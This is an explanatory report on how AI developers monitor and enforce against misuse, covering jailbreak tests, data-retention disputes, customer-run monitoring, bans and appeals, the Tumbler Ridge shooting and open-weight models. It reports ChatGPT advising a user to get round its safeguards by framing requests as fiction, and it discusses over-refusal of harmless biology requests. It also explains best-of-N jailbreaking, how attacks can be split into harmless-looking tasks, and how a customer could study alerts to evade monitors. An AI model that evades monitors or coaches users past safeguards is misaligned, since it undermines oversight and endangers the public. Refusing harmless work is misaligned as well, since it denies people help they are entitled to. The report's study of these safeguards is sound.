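OpenAI was able to block a specific attack that its own automated search had found. With safeguards off, the best universal jailbreak from that search let GPT-5.6 Sol solve 83.0% of tasks in a test of cyber ability, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With safeguards on, the rate fell to 10.0%, and after further fixes it fell to zero. The zero rate applies only to this jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about.

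OpenAI strengthened GPT-6 Astra's own refusals. The company reports that, without its other safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's internal search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added protections against them.

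SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about half. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. At that rate, a biologist who asks dozens of questions a day could get a refusal every day.

These tests are better evidence than most companies' descriptions of their own monitoring, because people outside OpenAI tried to defeat OpenAI's monitoring. But they mainly cover real-time blocking. They don't measure how often OpenAI's account reviews find someone who has split an attack across several accounts. Outsiders could test that by running a harmless imitation of such an attack over several weeks and reporting whether OpenAI noticed.

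### Effects on society

The 2023 survey's statement on monitoring also covered how AI systems affect society, such as what people use them for and what happens as a result. Filters for dangerous requests reveal very little about this, so a company needs to look at ordinary conversations, which raises a privacy problem.

Anthropic's answer is Clio, a method for summarising millions of conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. The process has these main steps:

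1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions.
3. A model summarises each group, and the system removes groups with too few conversations or users.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains details such as names.

Anthropic used Clio to find the most common tasks people brought to Claude and to compare how speakers of different languages used it. To protect individuals, this version of Clio leaves out groups of conversations below a minimum size, which makes it poorly suited to detecting rare misuse. If the minimum is 50 conversations and only five people ask about the same pathogen, the results won't include their group.

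The privacy protections are also open to question. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone might extract private information from Clio's summaries. Several of the protections depend on a model recognising personal details, and models make mistakes. Summaries are still much less intrusive than having staff browse conversations, but a company shouldn't treat them as anonymous just because a model gave them a high grade.

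Clio also measures how people use a model, not the effects of that use. It could show that many students ask for help with essays, but not whether they learn less, because the provider sees their conversations but not their exam results. Case studies of misuse don't show how common a harm is either. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical ones.

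Companies have published much less about monitoring effects on education, work or public debate than about detecting dangerous requests, at least in the documents that accompany new models. In the safeguards sections of its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards, OpenAI gives detection rates and test results for biology and cybersecurity, but no comparable figures for these broader effects. They are harder to measure, and no provider can measure them alone, but a provider could publish regular summaries of use in a consistent form and let outside researchers compare those summaries with school results, employment records or surveys.

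## Can use be monitored if customers want no records kept?

A company can find an attack split across several conversations only by comparing them, so someone must store them. Many large business customers have contracts that bar the provider from storing them. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the answer. Real-time filters still check each request, but the provider cannot later read it alongside the others.

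### What zero data retention covers

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may include prompts, answers and classifier results. Customers who want zero data retention need OpenAI's approval, and they become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's rules. Some features, including fine-tuning, are not eligible and may still leave records.

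Zero data retention has exceptions too. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material because US law requires it to report such material. Anthropic can store content to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It may therefore know that an account has set off a filter 40 times without being able to read the requests.

The typical buyers are banks, hospitals and law firms, which hold restricted information such as privileged legal material. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that lets another company store such data has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Stored records can also leak, or a court can demand them. In a copyright suit brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally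 have deleted. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that, by OpenAI's account, the order did not affect ZDR customers because OpenAI never had their data.

### Why patterns need stored records

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If, hypothetically, each of 500 versions had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one would get through about 92% of the time. Without records, the provider can't tell that the 500 requests came from one user.

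If most of the failed attempts in this example set off a classifier, a provider that kept only the classifier results would still notice hundreds of alarms from one account. A better argument for keeping whole conversations is that an attacker can split the work into requests that each look harmless, so that none of them raises an alarm.

Stolen API keys cause a similar problem, because a thief's requests may look ordinary individually but differ from the owner's usual work over a week. AI agents can also spread an attack across sessions automatically. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

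Anthropic has a good case for keeping records, but a weaker one for keeping them for exactly 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company never argued for that number. A patient attacker can get round any fixed period. Someone who carried out one step of a five-step attack every two weeks would never have more than three steps on record at once.

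### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention rule on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models, so customers with zero-data-retention (ZDR) contracts had to switch retention on to use them. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when automated systems have flagged something, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

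The rule most affected customers of Amazon Bedrock, who had been able to use earlier Claude models without their data leaving Amazon's cloud, AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the new models worked in only one retention mode, which sent prompts and answers to Anthropic and allowed human review. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* argued that once data left AWS, using Bedrock was like buying directly from Anthropic, but with fewer features.

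Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic conceded in an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". But it called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

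OpenAI instead promised to keep offering ZDR. It made the promise on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September.

Some coverage overstated the change. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests that the requirement had ended. As The Stack reported, customers still had to store data that Anthropic's systems could monitor, but they could now store it in their own cloud accounts.

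Anthropic did, however, give eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. The system opened to customers in November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported on the 23rd in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. For nearly 12 weeks, these customers could use the models without the monitoring across requests that Anthropic had called essential in August. The filters on single requests still ran, and the extra risk from established businesses may have been small. Still, the exception suggests that Anthropic saw the monitoring as less essential for some customers than its risk report had implied.

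### How the two systems work

Suppose that an employee uses a law firm's account to plan a break-in to a client's network over several days. If the firm has ZDR with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The firm's software sends each request to OpenAI, and the usual filters check it separately.
2. The prompts and answers go into storage that the firm controls, which it has to set up beforehand.
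3. OpenAI's automated system examines related requests together.
4. If the system finds a worrying pattern, the firm gets a full alert. OpenAI gets only the category of activity and its severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The firm can investigate using its own records and, if it appeals, choose what to show OpenAI.

OpenAI also has a version, called Private Retention, in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. After giving a customer written notice, OpenAI can require this version by making a model ineligible for ZDR for that customer. Staff can't review the content unless the law requires it. For at least some uses, OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests. Sampling could miss the attacks the system is meant to catch. If, hypothetically, OpenAI kept a random 10% of unflagged requests, it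 would have both halves of a two-part attack only 1% of the time.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let a customer keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, work on biological weapons, and stolen credentials. They can also detect an agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. When they find a pattern of such activity, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects and investigates the case. Anthropic's staff don't have to review anything, and they can't read the conversations.

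| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records sit | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses |
| What the customer receives | A full alert | A Safety Case |
| What the developer's staff receive | Category and severity | No content, and no alert that they must review |
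| Who follows up | OpenAI and the customer | The customer |
| Availability in late November 2026 | An option for approved customers | Public beta for eligible customers |

In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia summed up the disagreement in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. Within two weeks, Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI by leaving both with the customer.

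Not every customer can get these terms. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to design its system, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. A small clinic or law firm may have the same duty of confidentiality as a large bank, but Anthropic's access request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that applying does not guarantee access. Customers with ZDR contracts who don't qualify are still subject to the 30-day rule, which Anthropic extended to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

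### What the software can read

Both companies promise that their staff can't see the content, but software still has to read it, even when the customer controls the encryption keys. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* explains how its existing system for customer-held keys works. The customer holds a master key that OpenAI never sees. OpenAI creates separate keys for the data, and the customer's key system encrypts each one with the master key. To read the data, OpenAI's software sends a request to the customer's system to decrypt the relevant key. The software can read whatever it has permission to decrypt until the customer withdraws that permission.

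Customers therefore have to trust that the software reports only what the company says it does. Special hardware could let them verify some of this instead. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads a privacy team at OpenAI, proposes combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs a program in protected memory that even the machine's operator can't inspect. Remote attestation lets a customer check cryptographically which program is running before handing over any data.

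Tetali acknowledges unsolved problems, including software updates and appeals. A monitor has to change as attackers find ways round it, and each update would need a new check. Customers who could inspect the whole monitor would know that it leaked nothing, but dishonest ones would also learn how to avoid detection. An independent auditor could instead inspect the program on customers' behalf, without publishing its rules.

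OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now cites one. Anthropic published a paper on its June retention rule. Around the time of the announcements, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* criticized both companies for not explaining how their software would read data that their staff couldn't see, and for not publishing an independent audit. A company's own paper could provide that explanation, but it can't serve as an independent audit.

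### Who monitors on other companies' clouds?

Anthropic no longer needs Bedrock customers to send it their conversations. AWS's *Data retention* now calls that arrangement a legacy mode. In a newer mode, AWS staff do any human review, and the model's developer doesn't see the content. Some developers require Amazon to carry out such reviews as a condition of offering their models.

Bedrock's data retention rules differ by model. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged. AWS stores far less private data under the second rule, but if every part of an attack looks harmless, there is no record of it unless the customer keeps one. Eligible customers can ask for full zero data retention (ZDR) on the OpenAI models.

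The table shows the arrangements for Anthropic's Mythos-class models.

| Where the customer buys | Where records sit under the 30-day rule | Who runs Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud | Google | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not stated | Not yet available |

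The products in the second and third rows both involve AWS. Amazon operates Bedrock, but Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's own service, so Anthropic handles its retained data.

On Bedrock and Google Cloud, all data stays with the cloud company. This protects customers' privacy but makes it harder for Anthropic to link accounts the way it did when it traced the networks that were copying Claude. An attacker could split requests between the two services, and neither cloud company would have the full set. To catch this, the companies would have to share at least some information about suspicious accounts.

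### Can a customer police itself?

When alerts go to the customer, how much protection is lost depends on who is misusing the model:

| Who is misusing the model | Developer keeps the records | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rogue employee | Developer's reviewers may misread the work | Employer investigates, and OpenAI can act | Employer investigates |
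| A thief with a stolen key | Developer may notice unusual use | Owner investigates, and OpenAI can act | Owner investigates |
| The company itself | Developer can read flagged content and ban the company | OpenAI can act, but without seeing the evidence | The company receives the alert about itself |
| One attacker using several customers' accounts | Developer can compare the records | OpenAI can compare only categories and severity | Each customer sees only its own part |

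Having customers monitor their own use works best against a rogue employee. The law firm knows whether its employee had permission to test the client's network, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess. Large banks already watch for misconduct by their own staff and have people cleared to read the material. But according to Help Net Security, customers must now staff the alert queue themselves. A firm without trained people may let alerts pile up.

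Sending alerts to the customer works worst when the customer itself is misusing the model. If a firm's directors were using Claude to break into competitors' systems, the alert would go to their own firm. They could ignore it, or use it to work out which behaviour the monitor detects and avoid that behaviour next time. Anthropic still runs real-time filters and checks which organisations are eligible. But it had justified the 30-day rule partly by the threat of state-sponsored espionage, and a government's front company would receive the alerts about its own spying.

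OpenAI has more power here because it receives its own signal and can suspend the account. But it has to decide without reading the conversations, which a company's staff would normally do to separate the real alerts from the many false ones. If OpenAI acted on the category and severity alone, it could cut off a hospital for legitimate research. If it asked for an explanation first, a dishonest customer could show it only the innocent conversations. A customer that controls the storage might also delete records before the system compares them, unless the system can detect that they were missing.

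OpenAI has reserved a stronger power, called Safety Retention, for serious cases. If it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", OpenAI can make models ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, then store flagged content and have staff read it. It must first notify the customer in writing. A guilty customer could stop when the notice arrived, and the records of its earlier activity would still be in the customer's own storage.

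## What happens to users who are caught?

When OpenAI suspects misuse, one mild response is to notify the customer in writing that it will start storing their conversations. Companies can also ban users, sue them or report them to the police. The 2023 survey did not cover enforcement, so there is no expert consensus to compare companies with, but companies publish some figures and describe some cases. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user without telling the police, a decision that had led to 38 lawsuits by September 2026.

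### From a warning to a police report

| Response | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | OpenAI warns organisations that repeatedly send dangerous requests | Tells a determined user that the company has noticed |
| Loss of a feature | Anthropic can narrow or revoke an approval for cybersecurity work | The rest of the account stays open |
| Ban | Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months | The user can open another account or go to a competitor |
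| Sharing details with other companies | Other companies' reports helped Anthropic trace the networks that copied Claude | Mistakes spread along with the information |
| Lawsuit | Microsoft sued people who resold stolen access | Slow, and the defendants may live abroad |
| Report to the police | OpenAI gave Canadian police a school attacker's second account | May come too late, or send police to an innocent person's door |

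According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding messages and any pattern of behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop the person from opening new ones. OpenAI investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, and notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may tell the parent about signs of acute distress.

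Anthropic's Safeguards team can warn a user, suspend the account or close it. The company's listed grounds for a ban include repeated violations of its Usage Policy and opening an account from a country it doesn't serve. Since 12 November 2026, its rules have also barred sustained, needless cruelty towards its models.

Users banned by either company can appeal, but only to that company. At Anthropic, the user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form, which goes to the Safeguards team. People with personal accounts can still log in to export their data.

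### Eleven million bans

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the most direct figures on bans and appeals. The table also includes earlier figures from its January 2026, August 2025 and February 2025 editions.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
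| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic doesn't explain why bans rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026. Networks that open thousands of accounts, like those that copied Claude, may account for some of the rise. Anthropic had also widened its stated grounds for bans by January 2026, adding violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions to the Usage Policy violations it cited in August 2025. The total is a poor measure of dangerous misuse because it counts a student who used Claude from an unsupported country the same as a criminal who used it to write malware.

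The appeals are the best evidence of wrongful bans. Anthropic reversed 42,000 in six months, or about 0.4% of the accounts it banned in that period. But only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. If the other bans were wrong just as often, the number of mistakes would be:

11.4 million × (42,000 / 398,000) ≈ 1.2 million

The true number is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. It could still be far above 42,000, since some honest users give up and Anthropic may reject some good appeals. The success rate of appeals also tripled in 2026. Either Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers became more willing to admit them.

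Campaigners at No AI Lockout complain that ordinary users get only "a form and silence", while a public post can sometimes get a company to look at a case again. They cite the 3.3% success rate of appeals from late 2025. A rate that low could mean that the process is unfair or that nearly all of the bans were right. Anthropic could help outsiders tell which by publishing how long appeals take and its reasons for overturning bans.

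### What other companies count

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no total for bans, but it does give the number of reports OpenAI sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that reviews reports of child abuse material and passes them to the police. OpenAI sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026, compared with Anthropic's 15,079. ChatGPT has many more users, so the higher figure does not mean that they are more likely to offend. The number of offenders is also unclear because OpenAI may report the same user or image several times, as it explained in an earlier report.

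Google and Microsoft report child abuse material for all their services together, so it is hard to tell how much involved Gemini or Copilot. Neither company appears to publish how many accounts it has banned from its chatbot. Google's threat reports describe how state-backed hackers use Gemini and mention disabling accounts, but give no total.

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI also reported disrupting more than 40 networks. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) added eight case studies, mostly of scams and covert influence campaigns. In one, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations,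 which let OpenAI's investigators see activity that went far beyond ChatGPT.

None of these counts shows how much misuse the companies missed. A company could make a rough estimate with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose, with invented figures, that its classifiers find 1,000 abusive accounts, outside tips lead to 100, and 20 accounts are in both groups. The classifiers caught a fifth of the accounts in the tips, so if they caught the same fraction of all abusive accounts, the total would be:

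1,000 × 100 / 20 = 5,000

The company would have found 1,080 and missed nearly 4,000. Outsiders and classifiers probably tend to notice the same conspicuous cases, which would make the estimate too low. Even a low estimate would be more informative than another total of bans.

The counts also leave out how many banned users returned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a probably Russian influence operation that had used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. A company can count the returning users it recognises, but the most careful ones will look like new customers.

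### Spies, stolen keys and shared warnings

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people intervening for a few important decisions.

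Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days tracing its extent. It banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets. Anthropic gave no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the attacks had gone unnoticed. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same group or check Anthropic's claims.

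In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that a group was using API keys stolen from Microsoft's customers to reach OpenAI's models on Azure. The group had built software to get around the safeguards and resold access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Closing the accounts would have punished the customers whose keys the group had stolen. Microsoft instead cut off the group's access and, in December, sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court in Virginia.

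The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. According to Microsoft, members of the group then began blaming one another, and some wrote to the company's lawyers to identify others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in several countries. A ban could not have given Microsoft the website or the names, as the lawsuit did, but naming the four took about seven months from the discovery.

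Both cases depended largely on one company's own records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so each developer may see only part of an operation. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. How much they have shared is not public.

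Child protection shows how useful sharing can be. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC. More than four-fifths of them (12,614) came from matching uploads against digital fingerprints of abuse images that someone had already identified. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued before.

A shared list of banned people would be riskier than a shared list of images. If all developers had refused everyone Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, the 42,000 people whose accounts were wrongly closed could have lost access to every major model while they waited for their appeals. Sharing malware samples or network addresses does less harm when the information is wrong.

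### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then six people at a secondary school, five of them children. DW reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

OpenAI's abuse detection had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Staff then considered banning the account and referring it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). About a dozen employees debated the referral, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fortune (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning"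 that met its threshold.

Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province of British Columbia alleges that the reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that OpenAI's leaders refused. No court has tested that allegation, but what OpenAI needed to fix depends on whether it is true. If managers overruled the reviewers, OpenAI needed a rule about who has the final say, whereas if the reviewers themselves saw no imminent danger, it needed better criteria or training.

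The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI found a second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police. OpenAI also had no established contact at the RCMP. The day after the shooting, its staff attended an already scheduled meeting with provincial officials and did not mention the account, according to the province, as reported in SeekYourSounds. A day later, they asked the province how to reach the RCMP.

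The full conversations still aren't public, so outsiders can't properly judge how clear the warning was. *Mother Jones* reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting questions as fiction, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). OpenAI refused to give the chats to the provincial government. It is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

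The strongest evidence that the old threshold was too high is O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its revised criteria. Staff can now refer an account even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which its software flags violence.

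O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before the letter, so at least some of it probably preceded the shooting. OpenAI could then have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, starting with those that staff had considered referring. Such a review would have taken little work, since the company had already found the accounts, but the letter doesn't mention one.

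In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) later complained that OpenAI's commitments had "yet to be matched by meaningful action" for the people most affected.

OpenAI promised in February to work on transparency about its referrals, but its transparency page does not show how often it refers users to the authorities. OpenAI does publish the number of government requests it receives for user data, which rose from 309 in the second half of 2025 to 794 in the first half of 2026. It disclosed data in response to 209 of the 309 requests.

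### Should companies have to warn the police?

The plaintiffs are asking an American court to recognise a duty that no court has yet applied to an AI company. On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counted this as the 38th case filed in that court over the shooting. The first claim draws on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision that a psychotherapist may have to take steps to protect someone a patient threatens.

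The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge danger, while a reviewer at OpenAI reads text from a stranger who may be writing a novel. But the province argues that OpenAI's own staff had read these conversations and identified a credible risk, not that OpenAI should have understood every user. It also claims that OpenAI negligently supplied ChatGPT again, through the new account, to someone it had already cut off for violent misuse.

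OpenAI has not yet answered the substance of these claims. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that the company wants the cases heard in Canada because the victims, police, school officials and much of the evidence are there. The province replies that OpenAI made the decision in the United States.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, but it had not passed by December. The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says that companies would have to publish their policies and statistics, rather than report incidents. As introduced, the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to call the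 police in June 2025. A parliamentary committee will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

British Columbia's attorney general has also asked for changes to Canada's Criminal Code, but the federal justice minister's office replied that the code already applies to technology companies. In the United States, 21 prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December, asking them to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), the prosecutors complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy on alerting the police. OpenAI says it notifies the police of imminent and credible threats, but it decides which threats qualify.

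The case for a legal duty to report users is strongest when a ban does the least to prevent harm. A scammer who uses ChatGPT to write to hundreds of victims loses a useful tool when OpenAI closes the account, but someone planning a shooting can carry it out without a chatbot. The ban also stops the company from seeing what that person is thinking, so if the company tells nobody else, the only people who know about the danger can no longer monitor it.

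But a false report can also do harm. After the shooting, OpenAI said it tries to avoid over-enforcement because having police arrive at your home can be distressing. Many people write about violence because they are frightened, angry or writing fiction, and some would stop seeking help if they thought the police might read their words. If a company could be sued for missing an attacker but not for making false reports, it would have a strong reason to report many harmless people.

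A badly written duty could also discourage companies from looking for misuse. If liability depended on what staff knew, companies would be legally safest with no human reviewers. They would also have a legal reason to favor customer-run monitoring of the kind Anthropic now offers. A law could reduce this problem by regulating the process instead. It could require companies to have trained people review serious threats under written criteria, record why they did or didn't refer each case, and publish the totals.

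US law already requires companies to report child abuse material, and NCMEC reviews those reports before the police get them. No similar organization reviews reports of violent threats. If one existed, company reviewers could send it worrying but ambiguous cases instead of sending them directly to the police. It would need staff who could respond quickly, and a company with users worldwide would need similar organizations in many countries.

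## How far do open-weight models undo these practices?

OpenAI could ban the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and could have called the police, because the conversations ran through its servers. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented machine, no AI company sees the conversation or has an account to close. The 2023 survey's statement against unsafe open-sourcing drew more disagreement than almost any other, but the dispute then was mostly about future models. By November 2026, anyone could download a model about as good at hacking as the ones Anthropic had restricted a few months earlier.

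### What survives a download

A company can stage access to a model only before it releases the weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model together. Their preliminary assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models on cyber tasks. If they had found the opposite, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

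Offering a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights doesn't test how people will misuse altered versions. Users of the hosted model can't train away its refusals, so that misuse begins only after the weights are released, when the developer can no longer withdraw them.

For open-weight models, the only customer screening left is a licence. Meta's Llama licences, for example, forbid using the models for weapons and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. A business with lawyers will probably comply, but a criminal can accept the terms and ignore them, and Meta has no practical way of finding out.

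Monitoring and bans remain possible wherever a company hosts the model for others. That covers more use than one might expect, because the best open models are enormous. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights need this much memory:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

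That would fill 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people will buy access from a host instead. For instance, the data company Snowflake added models from DeepSeek and Z.ai to its platform in August, according to Semafor's *Momentum builds for Chinese models* (2026). A host can choose to check customers and look for misuse, but a user it bans can move to a competitor offering the same model. The size barrier is also temporary. The *Open-weight models* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

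The Chinese company Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3, its August 2026 model, by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the training is part of the weights, so anyone running a copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

The training was not hard to get around either. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. But an attacker with the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, since further training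 can remove the refusals altogether.

### How many months behind?

Researchers usually measure the distance between open and closed models in months. The simplest method comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*:

gap = D − T

An open model's lag is the time between the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well and the open model's release. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The lag doesn't measure how much the best closed models have improved since then, and Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

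Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares when open and closed models reach the same score. CAISI has its own scale, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, as CAISI explained in its assessment of GLM-5.2:

odds multiplied by 10^(extra points / 400)

If one model solves half the tasks (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves about 91% of them (odds of 10 to 1).

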